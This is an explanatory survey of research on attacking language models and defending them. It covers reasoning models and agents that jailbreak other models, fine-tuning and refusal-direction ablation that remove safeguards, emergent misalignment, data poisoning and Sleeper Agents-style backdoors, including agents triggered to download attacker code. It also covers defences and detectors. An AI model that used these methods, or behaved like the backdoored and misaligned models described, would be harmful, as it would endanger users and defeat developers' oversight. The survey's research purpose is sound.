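Chao and colleagues had to build a procedure around their attacking model. By 2025, developers were selling reasoning models, which write out a plan before they answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested whether these models could jailbreak other models with instructions alone. The researchers gave four reasoning models a harmful request and a page of instructions, then let each talk to nine target models for ten turns without human intervention. The 70 requests covered subjects such as cybercrime, poisons and weapons. Three models judged the answers. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also an attacker and a target, and another, Grok 3, was also a target. An answer counted as a success only if it got the top score, which the researchers reserved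 for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

The headline success rate of 97.14 per cent is the share of requests (68 of 70) for which at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a top score, not the share of conversations that ended in a jailbreak. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90 per cent of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71 per cent and Qwen3 235B on 13 per cent. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy, and sometimes stopped acting as the attacker and worked to prevent the jailbreak.

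The targets differed even more. At least one attacker got a top-scoring answer from DeepSeek-V3 on 90 per cent of requests, from GPT-4o on 61 per cent, from OpenAI's o4-mini on 34 per cent and from Claude 4 Sonnet on 3 per cent. The conversations made a difference, since no target gave top-scoring answers to more than about 4 per cent of the requests when the researchers put them directly.

The attackers mostly used flattery, claims of an educational purpose and invented scenarios. People had supplied these tactics in the attackers' instructions, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond them. The attacks were "autonomous" only in the sense that nobody helped during the conversation. The researchers could not check whether all the answers were accurate, so some of the successes may have been confident but wrong answers. They also warn that better reasoning models will be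 better at breaking other models' safety training, but four attackers are too few to settle whether this is true.

### Attackers that evolve or learn

*Claudini* (2026) describes coding agents that write the search program, whereas PAIR and the reasoning models write the prompts themselves. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 published methods, both variants of GCG and alternatives to it, with their scores, and let it propose, run and revise new ones. The agent developed its methods on small open models, using random strings of tokens as the target text. One of them then succeeded in every prompt-injection test against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist such attacks, compared with 82 per cent for the best existing method. Each test only required the model to print a single harmless word. Another set of agent-written methods beat the older ones against an open-weight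 model that screens messages for other systems.

Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning existing ideas. When the agent started with only GCG and access to the internet, it did far worse. The attacks need access to the target model's parameters, so *Claudini* does not show that an outsider could use them on a closed product.

In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to attacks that use only prompts. They turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs and had an agent based on Kimi K3 revise them, combine them and invent others. The agent tested the new programs on four target models and kept only those that beat the programs they came from. Revision raised the average success rate of the original methods from 18.8 to 47.3 per cent. The success rate of one method, which replaces words with emoji, rose from 0.5 to 60.5 per cent, so a method that no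 longer works may still contain a useful idea.

The researchers then tested the collection on three models that they had not used to develop it. The agent had 50 harmful requests and could make at most ten queries for each. It succeeded on 100 per cent of the requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80 per cent against Gemini 3.8 Flash. These were recent commercial models, though by October 2026 none was its maker's strongest. The result for Sol may overstate the method's effectiveness, because a smaller GPT-5.6 model was among the four used in development. A single model judged the answers, and people who checked a sample largely agreed with it. The agent could choose a different program for each request, so these rates do not show that it had a universal jailbreak.

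In a smaller test of 20 requests on Gemini, the same agent succeeded on 25 per cent without the collection of programs, 50 per cent with the original 47 and 75 per cent with the full collection. An agent based on Grok 4.6 improved only from 30 to 50 per cent, so the attacking model still has to choose and adapt the programs well.

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) updates the attacker's own parameters, rewarding it for writing prompts that obtain the forbidden answer. A well-trained target refuses nearly everything at first, so the attacker has no reward to learn from. The researchers therefore began with a version of the target whose refusals they had weakened, and restored them in stages as the attacker improved. The attacker had nine billion parameters, and the targets were two larger open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's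 gpt-oss-120b.

When Burzyński and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each dangerous subject, success per attempt ranged from almost nothing to 50 per cent on Gemma and from 26 to 61 per cent on gpt-oss. An attacker trained on eight subjects at once also worked on 39 others, with average success rates of 44 and 54 per cent, though an older training method did better on those subjects. They did not test any closed model. Their method needs the target's weights to make the weakened versions, so developers have an advantage over outsiders.

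### The same search in developers' hands

Tools now do much of the skilled work of jailbreaking that people used to do. A DAN author in 2023 had to invent a persona and keep revising it as OpenAI updated ChatGPT. With a system like RedDarwin, someone can supply the request and let an agent choose the method, read the refusals and try again. Building RedDarwin still took expertise, and the system relied on dozens of methods that people had published. Using the answer also takes knowledge, because none of these tools gives a novice a way to be sure that the instructions are correct.

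Developers reply that they can run the same searches first. Burzyński and colleagues note that leading companies now use automated attacks to find and fix weaknesses before release. OpenAI, for example, uses GPT-Red to generate attacks for training its models. A developer can use the parameters of its own closed models, test as much as it likes without being banned, and keep the most effective attacks private. *Claudini* argues that any defence should at least survive an automated search for new attacks.

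This work can make a large difference. Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 faced the same attackers in the tests by Hagendorff and colleagues, and the rates were 3 and 90 per cent respectively. But Ma and colleagues report 92 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Their requests and judges were different, but the result suggests that a model that does well against one attacker may not do well against the next. Finding one weakness is also easier than fixing every weakness of the same kind, since attackers can recombine the ideas behind methods that developers have already patched.

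Partial fixes are less valuable when an attacker can keep trying. If training cuts the chance of success per try by 90%, an attacker can usually compensate with ten times as many tries, which would raise the cost of the GPT-4o attack from $9 to $90. A company that hosts its model can limit requests and patch the model for all its users at once, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep the unpatched version and attack it indefinitely.

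## Removing safeguards by retraining the model, from 2023

A jailbreak has to succeed with every new request, but someone who can train the model further can weaken its refusals once and then ask for anything in plain words. By 2023 there were two ways to do this. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2, which anyone could download and retrain. OpenAI had begun to offer fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo as a service. Customers uploaded example conversations, OpenAI ran the training, and customers could then use the new model without seeing its weights.

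### Ten examples for twenty cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained each model on up to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. In separate runs, they used Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions and helpful replies. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies with the highest score, before and after training.

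| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training GPT-3.5 on ten examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama 2 on them took five parameter updates. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had learned to comply with requests in general, not just the ten they were trained on.

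Fine-tuning on harmless data has a smaller effect but affects more people. If Tarn, a kettle company, fine-tuned a model on friendly answers about limescale, the resulting assistant could refuse fewer harmful requests. Tarn might never find out, because it wouldn't think to test whether the assistant helps with malware. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Refusals weakened more in some categories, including malware and fraud, than in others.

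### Why so little training is enough

Safety training leaves the model's knowledge of chemistry in place, so an attacker doesn't have to teach it any. If safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, as the shallow-alignment account holds, the attacker has little to undo. Developers use thousands or millions of examples to train a model to refuse, but that number is a poor guide to how many examples an attacker needs to remove the refusals.

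Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a more concrete reason in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The researchers ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged the activations for each group and took the difference, an arrow from the "harmless" average to the "harmful" one. They did this at many places in each model and kept the arrow with the most control over refusals.

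The geometry is easier to see with two dimensions. Suppose harmless requests average (1, 2) and harmful ones average (4, 6). The arrow between them is (3, 4), which has length 5, so an arrow of length 1 in the same direction is r = (0.6, 0.8). To erase this direction from an activation x, one measures how far x extends along r and subtracts that much:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

The model might represent a request to open Tarn's sealed base as (5, 5). This vector extends 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 units along r, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. The subtraction does not change anything the model represents at right angles to r, which in a real model is nearly everything, because there are thousands of other dimensions.

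Erasing the direction throughout the models mostly stopped them from refusing harmful requests. Adding it to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse those too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Since the intervention worked both ways, the direction evidently helps cause refusals rather than merely accompanying them.

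An attacker can also erase the direction permanently by editing the weights so that no part of the model can write to it. This takes no further training and no harmful examples. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen models complied with 78 to 84 per cent. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9 per cent without Meta's default system prompt, but only 22.6 per cent with it. Anyone who runs their own copy can leave the system prompt out, so the higher figure is the relevant one. Arditi and colleagues also found that nonsense suffixes like those GCG produces suppress the same direction, so two very different attacks seem to exploit the same weakness.

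Refusal probably involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal. It also cites Zhao and colleagues, who separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. A jailbroken model may still detect that a request is harmful but answer it. These findings don't help developers much, because erasing one direction was enough to disable most refusals in the models Arditi and colleagues tested.

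### The customer and the owner of a copy

A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's data, add its own data, test the resulting model and close the customer's account. Qi and colleagues tried several of these measures. OpenAI's general content filter flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful requests and 21 of the 100 answers, and the screening on its fine-tuning service let all of them through. GPT-4 flagged every example when asked to judge them. But it missed a small dataset that the researchers had made with nothing overtly harmful in it, and fine-tuning on that dataset still removed most of the safeguards.

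Adding safety examples to the training data was more useful. Mixing in 100 of them reduced the harmfulness rate after the 100-example attack from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent, still far above the original 1.8. A provider can also test the finished model before handing it over, although a backdoor may hide the bad behaviour during the test. These figures describe OpenAI's service in 2023. Qi and colleagues reported their findings to the company before publishing, and it may have tightened its checks since.

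None of these measures applies to someone who has downloaded the weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) argues that open models therefore need, in addition to refusal training, a safeguard that survives deliberate changes to the weights.

### Emergent misalignment

Retraining can also change a model's behaviour on subjects the training data did not cover. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes, so the flawed code alone cannot explain the change. The models seem to have learned something from examples in which the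 assistant quietly harmed its user.

The effect is known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, puts it at roughly 20 per cent for GPT-4o and 50 per cent for GPT-4.1. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found a rise of 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 on a general test of alignment. Training on risky financial advice can also cause the effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), it raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites an experiment in which training on insecure code did not cause the effect in Qwen3-32B.

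One explanation involves an internal direction, similar to the refusal direction. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different narrow datasets shifted along nearly the same direction. They argue that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one. "Give bad answers" may be a simpler adjustment than "give bad answers about investments and good ones about everything else".

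This is a roundabout method for an attacker who only wants a compliant model. It matters more to a provider, because a customer could misalign a model this way by accident, and a filter for weapons and malware may not block a file of sloppy code. Repairs can also seem more complete than they are. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to 0.1 per cent, but they still appeared occasionally when the prompt resembled the original coding data.

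### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the weights themselves hard to retrain. Their method, TAR, extends the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues used on images. There the simulated attacker altered a picture. Here it fine-tunes the model:

minimise over θ: a × average over attacks of [ L_safety(attack(θ)) ] + b × L_useful(θ)

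θ is the model's parameters, and attack(θ) is what they become after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them for 64 steps. L_safety is high if the attacked model has recovered the dangerous knowledge, L_useful is high if the model has become worse at ordinary tasks, and *a* and *b* set the balance between the two. The program runs an attack, sees how well it worked, and adjusts the original parameters so that the same attack would work less well.

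The choice of L_safety was crucial. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors large, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker quickly recovered. When they instead rewarded it for being as uncertain as possible about the dangerous text, it eventually learned to disrupt every step.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The scores below come from multiple-choice questions that test weapons-related knowledge, where random guessing would score 25 per cent.

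| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | Best rival defence after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

This was a large improvement, but accuracy on unrelated subjects fell by 10.6 points on average, which few companies would accept in a product. The improvement was also an average over attacks, and TAR still failed against some of them, particularly those that train only a small set of added parameters. An attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work. TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5 per cent against the ordinary one.

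O'Brien and colleagues, whose own defence is described below, report that two other teams later found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warns against relying too much on such methods in their current state.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning on models with safeguards against fine-tuning. Success rates rose from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that people who run their own copy of a model can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources than they need to retrain it. A defence tested only against retraining has therefore not been tested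 against the attacks that need the fewest resources.

### Leaving the knowledge out

All these defences are meant to hide or block something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could keep the model from learning it at all. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. A program first searched each document for a list of technical terms. The simplest version of the filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In another version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

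The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without multiple-choice options, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects. They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with other defences, which in earlier work had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers that O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison, but it did not recover the removed knowledge in the filtered models, because they had never learned it.

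When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, models trained on filtered data used it as well as any other model would. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage beat every defence tested, alone or together. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. Models trained on text without toxic material were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour, possibly because being rude or compliant takes no special knowledge.

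The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost of the attack's 10,000 steps at about $200, so the price of computing time will not stop anyone, but the need for good data might. The dataset used in the attack, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and it contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Someone who wanted data containing the dangerous knowledge itself would need experts to write or collect it, and people with that expertise have less need of the model. The post also notes that nobody seems to have measured how tamper resistance changes with model size, and 6.9 billion parameters is small.

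Filtering training data only partially may have very little effect. When OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss, it removed some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that cut.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Testing only the version meant for release would not have shown this, because that version refused every question in one set about creating biological threats and so scored zero. The retrained version scored above the human expert baseline on those questions.

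Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a frontier model from scratch. They took the attacker's role and retrained an open-weight model using OpenAI's own training methods. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

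The biology version improved considerably, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored below o3, then a leading closed model from OpenAI, on all but one of the company's internal biology tests, where it was one point ahead. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. The hacking version hardly improved. Without hints, both it and o3 failed every exercise that required a chain of steps through a simulated network. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, which practice at hacking did not fix.

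OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It released gpt-oss after its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this training did not bring the model to that level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

This is a far better test than counting refusals, though OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues admit that their datasets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not try adding back the filtered biology documents. They also compared their retrained model with rival open models without retraining those, which understates what the rivals could do and makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. Other developers appear to do less. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers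 rigorously test what their models can do after someone removes the safeguards.

### The dispute over release

O'Brien and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that open models tended to trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. They cite studies from 2024, so the gap may have changed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, cites researchers who say that China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its capability gap with the United States. The gap between the countries bears on the gap between open and closed models because the three open models OpenAI chose to compare with gpt-oss were all Chinese.

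A lag of this length limits what the safeguards on closed models can achieve. Even if a developer blocks every misuse of a dangerous ability in its closed model, an open model with the same ability may be available within a year, and anyone with a copy can remove its refusals in an afternoon. The safeguards would then only delay misuse, and how much the delay helps depends on what people do in that time, for example whether software companies fix the flaws that such a model could find.

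Supporters of releasing model weights say it leads to cheaper products, independent research and less concentration of power in a few companies. The case for research is strong, because Arditi and colleagues needed access to weights to find the refusal direction, as did the developers of most of the defences above. Supporters can also argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what is already available. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, some other open model already did about as well as gpt-oss, so withholding gpt-oss would have denied an attacker very little.

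Opponents reply that a release is permanent because the developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. Tamirisa and colleagues add that a developer who could foresee the tampering might be legally liable for the resulting harm.

Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in the marginal-risk argument. If every new open model scores two points higher than the best one already available, each developer can truthfully say that its release adds almost nothing, yet after twenty releases the score has risen by 40 points. The researchers therefore want developers to consider the absolute level of danger as well, and expect even small open models may reach "High" if progress continues at a similar pace.

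## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers, from 2023

An attacker needs a model's weights or an account with a fine-tuning service to retrain it, but he may only need to publish text or pictures that a developer later collects for training to poison it. When Gu and colleagues built their *BadNets* backdoors in 2017, they took the role of a dishonest supplier who controlled the whole training process. Since 2023, researchers have studied whether an outsider can plant backdoors through the public web, and whether the developer would notice.

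### Old web addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

Many large collections of training images are only lists of web addresses with captions, so whoever trains on them has to download the pictures, sometimes from a list that is years old. By then some of the domains have lapsed, and anyone can buy one and serve different pictures from the same addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found such domains in all ten of the datasets they examined. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the pictures in any of them. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, that is about 40,000.

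The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen image 60 per cent of the time. They also bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Training text from Wikipedia has a similar weakness. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, and a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained at that moment. The schedule was predictable enough for an attacker to edit an article just before a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits themselves, estimated from past editing records that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles this way, although limits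 on editing and account bans would probably keep the real figure lower. Most of the other language editions they studied were more vulnerable.

Their fix for the image datasets was a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. The publisher lists a hash beside each image's address, and the download program discards any picture that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted this, and the researchers added the check to the most popular download program. The check also discards harmless pictures that websites have resized or re-encoded. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

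For Wikipedia, they recommended taking snapshots in random order, or holding each one back so that editors could remove bad edits first. Neither remedy works for a general web crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editors.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor. They fine-tuned models to follow a conditional rule. One model wrote sound code when the prompt gave one year, and code with security holes when it gave the following year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that this kind of trigger looks harmless, unlike the rare strings used in most earlier backdoors.

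The researchers then put the models through the usual safety training, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and through adversarial training on prompts that brought out the bad behaviour. The backdoors remained, especially in the larger models. Adversarial training could make the problem harder to detect, because a model could learn to misbehave only when it saw the real trigger and not the testers' imitations.

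A likely reason for this persistence is that ordinary safety training uses inputs without the trigger. The model learns how to respond to those inputs, but nothing in the training contradicts what it has learned to do when the trigger is present.

The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so their result concerns how long a backdoor lasts once planted. It does not show that models develop hidden triggers on their own, that a stranger could plant one through a web page, or that removal is impossible. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a more specialised form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal activations, improved removal in the models tested even though the defenders did not know the trigger.

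### About 250 documents

A joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker does not need to poison more pretraining data to attack a larger model. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. Under that assumption, larger models would require more poisoned text, because developers train them on more text.

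In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. They intended the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

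They measured the gibberish by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −average of log p(token) )

Here p(token) is the probability of each token given the text before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step, so fluent text scores low and random text scores very high. The researchers counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

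The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The main runs used 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. The poisoned share of the training data was therefore:

share = 420,000 ÷ (20 × number of parameters)

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
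|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 poisoned documents worked on both. Under the old assumption, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents for the largest model. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution by clean text.

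They found the same pattern when they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples it had been trained on mattered far more than their percentage of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that varied between runs.

ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reported that 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor a model "of any size". The experiments behind this claim stopped at 13 billion parameters, well below the size of many current models. They checked for the backdoor at the end of pretraining and did not test whether it survived the safety training that follows.

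### Getting poison past the filters

An attacker who needs only a small number of documents must still get them into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely this is for comments that an attacker posts on other people's web pages. They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of developers' training text, and inserted comments into their own copies.

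About 3.4 per cent of the pages had a comment section. The program that extracts text from a page kept 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents, which is feasible with automation. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, failed completely because the extraction program does not pick them up.

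The figure of 250 may not apply to comments, though. Graf's comments averaged under 40 words on a page full of other text, whereas gibberish made up a large part of each document in the 2025 study. In a separate experiment, Graf and colleagues trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models learned the preference, but later training on clean conversations removed most of it. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent.

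### From gibberish to harmful actions

A backdoor that produces gibberish could disrupt a product but would not help anyone make a weapon or steal a password. Souly and colleagues also tested a more harmful backdoor by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference for Llama. But an outsider who posts on the web usually can't get poisoned examples into fine-tuning data.

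Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of harmful behaviour planted in pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1 per cent was poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that type commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's website, which would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

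The study compared two triggers. One was a rare string, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, and the other was a company's name in a file path, which would turn up naturally on that company's computers. Each test prompt was tried 32 times, and the attack counted as successful if at least one try produced a harmful command. At the highest dose, the attack on the largest model succeeded for 92.7 per cent of prompts with the file path and 10.5 per cent with the rare string. The later stages of training hardly reduced these rates. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than sample conversations in which an assistant followed it.

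That dose was about 500,000 documents. The researchers also did a single training run with 2,500 documents containing the rare string, and the agent then ran the harmful command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more poisoned text than had reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study. So harmful behaviour can survive from pretraining into a finished agent, but nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough for it. Hu and colleagues did not test smaller doses with the file path, the much more effective trigger. Their larger models kept more of the backdoor, whereas Graf's larger models kept less of the bias, so these small models are a poor guide to the largest ones.

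Poisoned training data can cause harm without a trigger. ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks* describes a study in which researchers replaced 0.001 per cent of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models made more harmful medical errors. A developer has a better chance of catching this kind of poisoning than poisoning with a hidden trigger, because ordinary medical questions can reveal it.

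### Why a clean test score proves little

Suppose the prankster on Tarn's customer forum has set up his orange juice tip to appear only when a prompt contains a certain three-word phrase. If he chose each word from a vocabulary of 30,000, there are 27 trillion possible phrases. If Tarn tested its assistant with a million different ones, it would have about one chance in 27 million of finding his.

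The poisoned agents in Hu's study also passed ordinary tests. After pretraining, the largest ones averaged 58.5 per cent on tests of general ability, against 58.3 per cent for an unpoisoned model. They never produced the harmful command on a standard set of ordinary tasks.

Researchers therefore look for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model. One approach relies on models memorising some of their training text. A scanner from Microsoft tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and checks which of these change the model's output and internal signals suspiciously. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in ten would still pass the test about a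 quarter of the time. The scanner did less well with models trained to write insecure code, whose output varies, and it may miss triggers that depend on context.

Other methods come close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one such method on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent. The method ranked a group of phrases similar to the trigger first, but none of them set off the backdoor, so an investigator would learn roughly where to look but would still have no proof.

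Defenders can also wait for the trigger to appear and try to detect it with a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from a model's activations while it is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that almost perfectly separated triggered from ordinary cases in sleeper agents. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reported similar results on models with up to 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. It also found that the internal features that recognise a trigger do not necessarily control the response, so blocking them might not stop the behaviour. In both cases, researchers had built the backdoors and could therefore check their results, which a company examining an unknown model cannot do.

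An attacker who knows the detection method can also adapt to evade it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scanned models' weights without running the models. The scan recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoored models, but from none of 16 made by an attacker who had prepared for it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that audits that question a model can also miss a planted loyalty to a particular person or group.

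Because no search for hidden triggers is dependable, Hu and colleagues recommend checking what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent eventually has to issue a command, which the permission limits used against prompt injection can block. These limits are less useful against a model that gives bad advice, since there is no command to block.

### Insiders and suppliers

An employee of the developer can poison training data much more easily than a stranger posting comments. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) compare the outsider's method to "spray and pray", because outsiders cannot tell whether their text will pass the filters or affect the model as they want. An insider can study the filters first and may also have access to the data for later training stages. That data is mostly private, and Banerjee and Aarne think it is probably checked less carefully than web text because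 companies expect attacks from outside.

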